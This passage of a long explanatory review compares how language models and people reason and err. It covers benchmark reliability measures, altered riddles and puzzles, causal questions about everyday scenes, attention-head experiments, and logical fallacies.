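Family pass^4 is the probability that 16 attempts, four on each of the four prompts in a family, are all correct. It equals the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. If the model in the example got the other three prompts right in every run, its family pass^4 would also be 33%. If it made one error in six on each of the four prompts, its family pass^4 would fall to (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%. Family pass@4, the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts is correct, would be 100% in both cases. The researchers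 call the difference between the two measures the reliability gap.

### How reliable the models were

These are the results for nine of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
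| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all 18 models, so the reliability gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, depends almost entirely on family pass^4. One error in 16 attempts fails the whole family, so small differences in accuracy become large differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points, because Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time and the researchers counted that as failure.

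On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes. This split varies a lot between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are within half a point of each other, which is possible only if nearly all its errors are on prompts that it almost always gets wrong. If the same number of errors were spread at random across prompts, it would have got all 16 attempts right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's scores are much further apart, so many of its errors are slips that it would not make in another run. Asking several times and taking the most common answer should therefore help Luna much more than Astra. A systematic error would produce constant failure, but these scores do not show whether a model gave the same wrong answer each time.

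The researchers conclude from the high family pass@4 scores that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. But a model succeeds on that measure if it answers any of the four prompts correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% even though it repeatedly failed about 2% of the individual prompts. Solving a similar prompt is some evidence that a model has the general skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the one it kept getting wrong.

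The failures seem to depend on details of individual prompts. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed attempt had failures on only one of the four prompts. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. Only 11 of the 324 attempts at the other three prompts failed. The researchers had checked by hand that all four prompts were unambiguous and followed the same logic.

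### What people found difficult

People and models had trouble with different kinds of task. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic seeds (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Models were most accurate on mathematical and symbolic seeds (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Across the 19 narrower categories with enough seeds to compare, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (same order). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

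Only the order of the categories can be compared, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model figures cover only the 136 that survived. This difference does not explain the reversal, since the five models used to select the seeds attempted all 315 and had the same order of difficulty. But selecting seeds that models failed may have exaggerated the reversal. A strong model probably fails at logic or arithmetic only when the task is long or fiddly, which also makes it harder for people, while a simple picture may be enough to make the same model miscount. A set of tasks chosen without regard to model failures would give a fairer estimate of the correlation.

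A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the people and four to the prompts. Some of the human errors were clerical slips, which the rules made more likely by forbidding copy and paste and character counters. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. Other errors resembled those of models, as when three of four people named a real treaty in response to a prompt about an event that had never happened.

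Within the final set, models did no better on seeds that more people solved. They averaged 89% on the seeds that all four people solved and 93% on those that three solved. This is a weak test, because the researchers had already removed seeds that fewer than three people solved, and one person's mistake is enough to move a seed from one group to the other. Still, at least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved.

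The exam also did not measure human reliability, because each person answered a seed once and never saw its variants. If people made errors at random at the 9.2% rate observed on the final seeds, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher if their errors cluster on a few prompts, as GPT-6.2 Astra's do. The results therefore do not show that people are more reliable than the best models on these tasks.

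### Wrong answers and extra thinking time

Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the models' wrong answers by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon gave the same cause in 84% of cases, although both were also among the models tested. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, partly because 58% of the prompts include pictures. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a role in 16%.

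Models can score far lower than this on other visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 visual tasks, including counting tangled loops and counting the connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 84.5% on *Humanity's First Exam*, so its accuracy depends heavily on what it has to do with the picture.

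Extra thinking time improved vision results only slightly. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 66.8% at low effort to 69.9% at high effort on vision tasks, but from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, more effort added 28.5 percentage points on prompts that restrict the wording or format of an answer, but only 1.9 points on counting objects. This fits the idea that written steps help a model carry out a procedure but can't supply details the model missed in the image.

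A small amount of reasoning often improved scores considerably. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on family pass^4 with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18 points between low effort and its highest setting, where it averaged only 204 reasoning tokens. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from its highest setting, but it already averaged 787 tokens at low effort, compared with 29 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Some of the differences between models therefore come from how much reasoning each setting produces.

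Models sometimes derive the correct result in their written steps and then give a different final answer. This happened in 42 of the 132 failures that Claude Fable 5.2 attributed to slips in carrying out a simple text procedure. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132.

### Familiar text and improbable answers

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a problem, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. McCoy, Yao and colleagues had proposed an explanation for errors like these in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models first learn to predict internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on tasks that are common in that text and on questions whose correct answer is a probable sequence of words, even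 when probability is irrelevant to the task.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and counting back the same number of places decodes any of them. The prompt told the model which shift to use and included an example.

GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the internet. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration of the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly with each of these three shifts, and fewer than 3% with any other. Frequency does not fully explain the differences in accuracy,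 since 13 is by far the most common shift in the text McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. They also replaced single words in ordinary sentences with unlikely ones. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

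Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of writing. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A model that has only partly learned the cipher gives some weight to wrong answers too. Suppose, for illustration, that "owl" fits the coded letters 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end that sentence. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of "own". McCoy and colleagues use the rule to predict behaviour and do not claim that models carry out this calculation.

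An altered riddle creates a similar conflict. Changing one word changes the correct answer, but the rest of the text has appeared many times on the internet with the original answer.

Training for reasoning weakened these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested a preview version of the reasoning model o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, such as making an acronym from the first or the second letters of a list of words. When they made the tasks harder, o1 again did better on the common versions. On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and the model used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

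### Altered puzzles

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling familiar text by making a famous puzzle easier while keeping most of its wording. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with 97 puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

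Every model did worse on the easier puzzles. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The answers often contained steps from the original solution. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof from the hard version even though the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

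To check that the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the altered ones with the familiar wording, which is good evidence that the wording caused some of the errors. o1 scored 77% on the 64 originals, 50% on the altered versions and 59% on the rewritten ones. The originals are the hardest of the three sets, so o1's higher score on them suggests that memory also inflated that score. On these 64 puzzles, o3 no longer did worse on the altered versions, scoring 75% compared with 73% on the originals.

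Malek and colleagues report no human results for their puzzles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave 30 riddles and altered versions of them to nine models and 100 people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. The results went in opposite directions:

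| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

This difference does not appear in overall accuracy, which averaged 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally.

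Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

The wording of the altered riddles does not force the error, since people saw the same wording and usually gave a suitable literal answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 91% accurate over both versions. The wording may still invite a clever answer, however. "How is this possible?" is an odd thing to ask about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, and a model might reasonably treat it as a trick question. Some of the other altered riddles are also strange questions, such as "What is not full of holes and can still hold water?"

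Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, likewise found that models did worse than people on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, although the models were nearly perfect on the originals. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

It is less clear whether more thinking time fixes the problem. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended thinking, so the same models may make fewer errors with it switched on. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 19.6 points on prompts about things that never happened or do not exist, though the exam has only three such families.

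Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that overrode an unusual but simple condition in a question and solved a more complicated standard problem instead. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that, in models trained to reason by imitating other models' output, irrelevant words in the question partly determined whether they reasoned briefly and directly or at length with backtracking. On arithmetic with altered rules, they usually reasoned too directly, and making them begin with "Okay" led to more backtracking and improved performance by up to 60%. On factual questions, they reasoned at length by default, although shorter answers beginning with "To" would have been more accurate.

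## Predicting cause and effect in everyday situations

Altered riddles misled models far more often than people, but on short questions about everyday cause and effect, people and models often get the same ones wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on such questions, then disabled parts of some models to find out why their errors resembled people's. The study appeared in June 2026, and the figures here come from the October revision.

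Studdiford and Lupyan contrast answering from a world model with answering by pattern matching. A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged and what causes what, and it works the same way whatever the things are. Someone who uses one knows that turning around doesn't move anything else, so a painting to the north stays to the north, and so does Chicago. Pattern matching responds to the whole scene, including details that should make no difference. Someone who relies on it might answer correctly about Chicago but wrongly about the painting.

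### Soup, stoves and compass directions

The test has 433 questions in 11 categories, which cover changes to objects, directions relative to a person (such as left or behind) and compass directions. Each question describes a scene with one gap and offers two ways to fill it. In one framing the gap is the outcome, and in the other it is the cause. In these four questions, Ali turns on the stove:

| Question | Right answer | People correct | Gemma-3-27B |
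|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Does it get warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% | Right |
| The soup gets warmer. Is it on the stove or the table? | Stove | 100% | Right |
| The soup is on the table. Does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% | Wrong |
| The soup gets colder. Is it on the stove or the table? | Table | 95% | Wrong |

Nearly everyone could reason back from the cooling soup to the table, but fewer than a third reasoned forward from the table to the cooling soup. A world model should support both inferences because they depend on the same facts.

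People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each question received about 18 answers on average, so the percentage for any single question is a rough estimate.

For the 42 open-weight models, which include Google's Gemma family, Studdiford and Lupyan measured which option the model favoured before it had written any reasoning. They calculated

score = logit(correct option) − logit(incorrect option)

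where a logit is the number a model assigns to a word before the software converts it into a probability. This is the same kind of measure that Li and colleagues used for walking and driving, except that a positive score now favours the correct option.

### How closely the errors match

Across the 22 groups of questions (11 categories, each in two framings), human accuracy and Gemma-4-12B's average score had a correlation of 0.89. People and the model both did better when an action changed something than when it did not. People were right on 92% of questions where an object's state changes, as when Ali pours water into a cup, and on 79% of those where it stays the same. Gemma-4-12B averaged 15.7 on the first kind and 2.7 on the second.

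Gemma-4-12B, the open-weight model that fitted the human results best, was only 61% accurate. Averaging over groups also hides a lot of disagreement. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote another 96 questions, using six scenes with 16 objects in each. In one scene, food or drink is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. When asked about coffee, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so of stew. Across all 96 questions, the correlation between people and Gemma-4-12B was 0.40, so the model's scores accounted for only about 16% of the variation in human accuracy. Gemma-3-27B, another model that fitted the human results well, got both questions about soup on the table wrong, although people had trouble with only one of them.

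The compass results are weaker than Studdiford and Lupyan suggest. People were right on 58% of compass questions about nearby objects and 64% of those about distant places. Studdiford and Lupyan explain this gap by saying that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. If so, people should do better on left-right questions about nearby objects than on those about distant places. Studdiford and Lupyan say in their discussion that they did, but the reported results are the opposite, with 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant places. The two groups also contain different questions, and the gap can disappear when the questions are closely matched. For example, when a box was east of Ali and Ali turned around, 36% of people correctly said that the box was still to the east. When the question was about Milwaukee instead of a box, 33% did.

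The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above people. Their errors matched people's less closely, partly because they made so few. Their accuracy also shows that a model can learn from human text without making most of these errors.

DeepSeek-R1 resembled people in one way, writing longer reasoning traces on the questions that people found harder, even after the researchers controlled for category, framing and Gemma-3-27B's score. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the strongest models still match patterns and have simply learned which ones suit the task, but they did not examine the models' internals to check. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so other researchers could test this on that model.

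### Inattention or a different reading

To test whether people scored only 71% on such simple questions because they were careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.84, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. Participants also wrote justifications for their repeated answers. The researchers checked whether some of the original participants had used chatbots, which would have made people and models look more alike than they are, and found no sign of it.

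However, a consistent misunderstanding of the question would also recur. Almost nobody says that the stew gets colder, so people probably read the question differently from how it was intended. Someone who mentions turning on a stove is usually about to cook, so participants may have assumed that the stew was about to go on it. Few people heat a cup of coffee on a stove, which would explain the higher score for coffee.

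Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one question, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close by, and participants must say whether it is then close to Ali or far away. The official answer is "close to", presumably because bowling balls are heavy, but only about 10% of people chose it. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely option. People usually mention a detail such as a stove because it matters, and models learn from text that people write, so models could learn people's interpretation of a question as easily as their reasoning errors. Sorting the written justifications by the assumptions they reveal would help to distinguish shared interpretations from shared errors.

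### Finding and disabling parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They often call these heads "neurons", a word that usually refers to a smaller component.

Each question had six variants. Three changed the right answer by altering a relevant fact, such as putting the painting south of Ali instead of north. The other three changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, so the right answer stayed the same.

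They then used a method called patching to measure how much each head responded to each kind of change. While the model processes the original question, the researchers replace one head's output with the output that head produced for a variant. Suppose the original score is 2. If the output from the mountain variant moves the score to 5 and the output from the south variant leaves it at 2, the head is content-sensitive. If only the south variant moves the score, the head is structure-sensitive. Patching every head takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated the effects from each head's direct contribution to the score. They checked these estimates by switching heads off, and the results agreed well.

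The researchers next fitted simple statistical models to predict human accuracy from the heads' outputs, and tested them on questions left out of the fitting. In Gemma-4-12B, the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than the structure-sensitive ones. With six or more heads, they explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation between questions. This advantage shrank to 5 points or less after the researchers controlled for category, framing and how common the wording was.

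Finally, they disabled heads by setting their output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive and continuing until half of all heads were off. The correlation between the model and people dropped quickly. It dropped less when they disabled the most structure-sensitive heads than when they disabled heads at random. The same pattern held on average across fifteen models.

Disabling parts of a model can also damage it in general, which would make its answers less like people's. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, which later layers depend on, so a fairer control would have disabled random heads from the same layers. Across the 15 models, disabling content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones. In Gemma-4-12B, though, disabling random heads lowered accuracy more but reduced the similarity to human answers less, which general damage does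 not easily explain.

The result also held on the 96 questions where only the object varied. That test was easier to pass because a head that does not use the object cannot predict that people do better with coffee than with stew.

These experiments are evidence of a mechanism in the models because the researchers changed a component and observed the effect. They could not do this to people, so they have only a pattern of answers. Someone might have a good world model of a kitchen but fail to use it when answering quickly, which would be a failure of performance, not competence.

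Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can use world models. Someone who says the painting is now to the south can notice the mistake after stopping to think. The language models also contained structure-sensitive heads, so neither people nor language models seem limited to pattern matching.

### Whether pattern matching counts as reasoning

Some researchers take fragile answers as a sign that models do not really reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

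Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small planning puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. Near that size, they also wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. A solver that understood the procedure should be able to apply it to larger puzzles, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve planning problems.

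But they compared models only with other models. People also fail to apply rules that they can state, so if this kind of inconsistency rules out reasoning, people do not reason either. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, point out that adults who can define an even number often mistake 798 for an odd one. Adults who agree that every three-sided polygon is a triangle still leave out lopsided ones when asked to pick the triangles. People's performance on formal logic also depends on the subject matter.

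Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas add that pattern matching can achieve more than its name suggests. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in various texts with invented words and asked models to translate the results. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", close to the original "He dragged a second chair".

Later results also make the puzzle failures look less fundamental. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that one solved a famous open problem in May 2026. To show that models do not reason, sceptics would need errors that models still make when they can write out their steps, and that informed people do not make under the same conditions. The altered riddles come closer to meeting this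 standard than the Tower of Hanoi does, but the models answered them without extended thinking.

Lupyan's side also still has to establish what causes the errors in people. If people match patterns, a sketch of the kitchen or a prompt to say where the stew is before predicting its temperature should reduce the difference in performance between the coffee and stew questions. A stronger test would use the content-sensitive heads to predict which new questions people will get wrong.

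Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people reason with causal models while language models rely on correlations in text, so similar answers come from different processes. They therefore reject comparing answers altogether. On this view, even a correlation of 0.89 gives no information about how a model arrived at its answers.

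They are right that giving the same answers as people cannot prove that models reason the same way. However, they also deny that models have any genuine reasoning, partly because models do worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. That evidence also comes from the models' answers, and people have similar lapses. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that the comparison includes people's instruments, colleagues and institutions but omits the search tools and human checks that surround a model in use. People also often reason from correlations, and much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others.

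Some experiments find a difference in causal reasoning, but it is the opposite of the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems where either of two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or its tank is empty. If the car won't start, finding the tank empty should make a flat battery less likely, because the empty tank already explains the problem. The students' estimates for one cause were only about 10 points lower when the other was present than when it was absent. For most models the difference was much larger.

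People also let one cause affect their estimate of another when it shouldn't have, an error that most of the models avoided. For example, an empty tank is no evidence about a car's battery before anyone has tried to start the car. The models followed the stated rules more strictly, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. Doing so is often sensible in real life. The problems also gave no base rates, so there was no single correct number.

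When the models wrote out their steps, their estimates still had rank correlations with people's of up to about 0.85, compared with 0.37 to 0.63 for the four older models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025). A high correlation can therefore coexist with different biases, which is another reason for caution about the 0.89. The tasks also differ, because Dettki and colleagues stated the causal links, while Studdiford and Lupyan left people and models to supply them from their knowledge of kitchens and compasses.

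To support their position, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would need a test of how a system reaches its answers, which a system with a causal model would pass and a system without one would fail. For instance, researchers could change a model's internal representation of where the soup is, then ask the model whether the soup will warm up, whether it will spill if someone bumps the table, and whether a person at the stove can stir it. If all the answers changed to fit the new location, it would be hard to argue that the model was only tracking correlations between words.

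## Logic problems and hidden rules

On the everyday causal questions, it was often unclear whether people and models had reasoned badly or had read the scene differently than intended. Logic problems and rule-finding puzzles are less ambiguous because they supply all the information the solver needs, and software can check the answers. Researchers can also predict what a human-like wrong answer would be, then check whether models give it. But these are laboratory problems, so the results do not show how often a model will make mistakes in ordinary use.

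### When beliefs interfere with logic

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. If all students read and some readers write essays, it does not follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept this argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept that if all students read and some readers are professors, then some students are professors, which is an argument of the same form. Psychologists call this difference a content effect, a change in how well someone reasons that is caused by the subject matter rather than the logical form.

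The Wason selection task produces a similar effect. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. When the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

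Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of both tasks to people and to models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People and all the models judged syllogisms more accurately when the logic agreed with common beliefs. On the card task, people and most of the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But only the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules.

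People and models differed more in their wrong choices. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. The models made this mistake less often, but they more often picked a card like F, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back. The models' choices depended partly on how the researchers scored them, and one scoring method brought them closer to people's.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. Models could copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text, or they could learn that most statements in that text are believable. Learning this would help them predict the text but mislead them when a logic problem has an implausible conclusion. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

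The effect has since become very small in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, judged 82.0% of syllogisms correctly when logic and belief agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 100% and 98.6%. Training for reasoning did not always remove the effect. The "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B scored 86.3% when logic and belief agreed and 58.3% when they conflicted. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites research that found content effects in other kinds of logical inference.

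A competition in 2026 built the effect into its scoring. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers used 960 syllogisms and calculated

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the size of the content effect. A system keeps its full accuracy as its score only if it does equally well on believable and unbelievable arguments.

### A theory that predicts particular fallacies

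Two solvers can find the same problems hard and still reach different wrong conclusions. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether models reach the specific conclusions that the erotetic theory of reasoning predicts. The philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues developed this theory to explain both good and bad human reasoning. It is called "erotetic", meaning "relating to questions", because it holds that people treat a statement that leaves several possibilities open as a question, and the next thing they learn as an answer to it.

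Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an unpublished experiment, 60% of people said yes. The theory explains their answer in four steps:

1. The first statement gives the reader two possibilities, one with Mary's ace and somebody's king, the other with John's queen and somebody's jack. The reader wonders which is true.
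2. The reader compares the news about Sally with each possibility. The king matches the first, and nothing matches the second.
3. The reader keeps the possibility that matches best and drops the other.
4. Mary has an ace in the only possibility left, so the reader concludes that she has one.

The mistake is in step 3. Sally can have a king while John has a queen and another player has a jack, and then Mary need not have an ace. A reader who asks "What if Mary doesn't have an ace?" reconsiders the second possibility and avoids the fallacy. Koralus's theory includes a mathematical proof that people who ask enough such questions reach the conclusions that logic supports.

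Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems with PyETR, software that can carry out these steps. The program started from standard patterns of argument, altered them at random (for instance by adding a negation or another possibility) and combined them until the theory predicted a fallacy. The researchers then gave the problems 12 mostly fanciful settings, such as alchemy and psychic powers, so that beliefs about the subject would neither help nor mislead.

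In one problem, an astronomer reports that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the error the theory predicts and concluded that moon 2 is visible. That does not follow, because asteroid B could be the only one visible.

### Predicted fallacies in 38 models

Richardson and colleagues asked 38 models what, if anything, follows from the premises of each problem. GPT-4.1-mini translated the answers into logical notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether each conclusion followed and whether the theory predicted it. The main measure was

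fallacy share = predicted fallacies / all logically incorrect answers

The researchers compared this share with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.360, so predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share of errors in higher-rated models. The percentage of correct answers averaged 40.6%, ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, and had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.04).

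The correlation of 0.36 is imprecise because it is based on only 38 models, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.61. That interval also treats the models as independent, although many come from the same few companies. Two other measures of capability, average benchmark score and the amount of computation used in training, also gave positive rank correlations, so the result probably does not depend on quirks of the Chatbot Arena ratings.

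However, the highly rated models did not commit more of the predicted fallacies overall. If a model commits the same number of fallacies but makes fewer errors of other kinds, fallacies make up a larger share of its errors. "More human-like errors" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that better models commit more human fallacies. The conference version of the study (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) has a more cautious title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*.

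The scoring also makes the missing correlation with correctness less surprising. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the premises, so repeating a premise or answering "nothing follows" was always correct. A model could have scored 100% by answering "nothing follows" every time, so the score reflects caution as well as logical ability.

Richardson and colleagues did not give the 383 problems to people, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They counted an error as human-like if it matched the theory's prediction. Experiments on other problems support the theory, but some of the generated problems have five premises about invented substances, and people might get those wrong in ways the theory does not predict. *Humans In Humans Out*, an earlier project from the same Oxford laboratory, HAILab, used a smaller set of problems with support from published human experiments. It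 also found that the theory predicted larger models' answers better, but it tested only OpenAI's models.

The prompts also required immediate answers, although reasoning models could first use up to 2,400 tokens of reasoning. The results therefore mostly concern quick answers from models released by early 2025. Reasoning may prevent many of these errors. The published test statistics imply that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, made only about two of the predicted fallacies in 383 problems, compared with about 25 for GPT-4.5.

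### Reversing the premises

The order of the premises makes no difference in classical logic, but it often changes people's answers. The erotetic theory can explain some of these changes. If the reader learns about Sally's king first, there are no possibilities to drop yet, and the reader keeps both possibilities when the longer statement introduces them.

When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, between 20% and 88% of fallacies turned into correct answers, depending on the model. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. This is good evidence that premise order affects many models, as it does people.

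The effect of reversing the premises is weaker evidence for the theory, as the researchers' own example shows. Without its setting, the problem's first premise is that either A or B is true, and its second is that A is either true or false. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly concluded that A is true. When the premises were reversed and the setting was changed, it correctly drew no conclusion. But the theory predicts the fallacy in both orders, because A appears in both premises and is the best match whichever comes first. The problem about moon 2 has the same form, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed the fallacy in the order in which Gemma avoided it. A change of order can evidently help a model for reasons the theory does not cover.

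### Working back from a wrong answer to a rule

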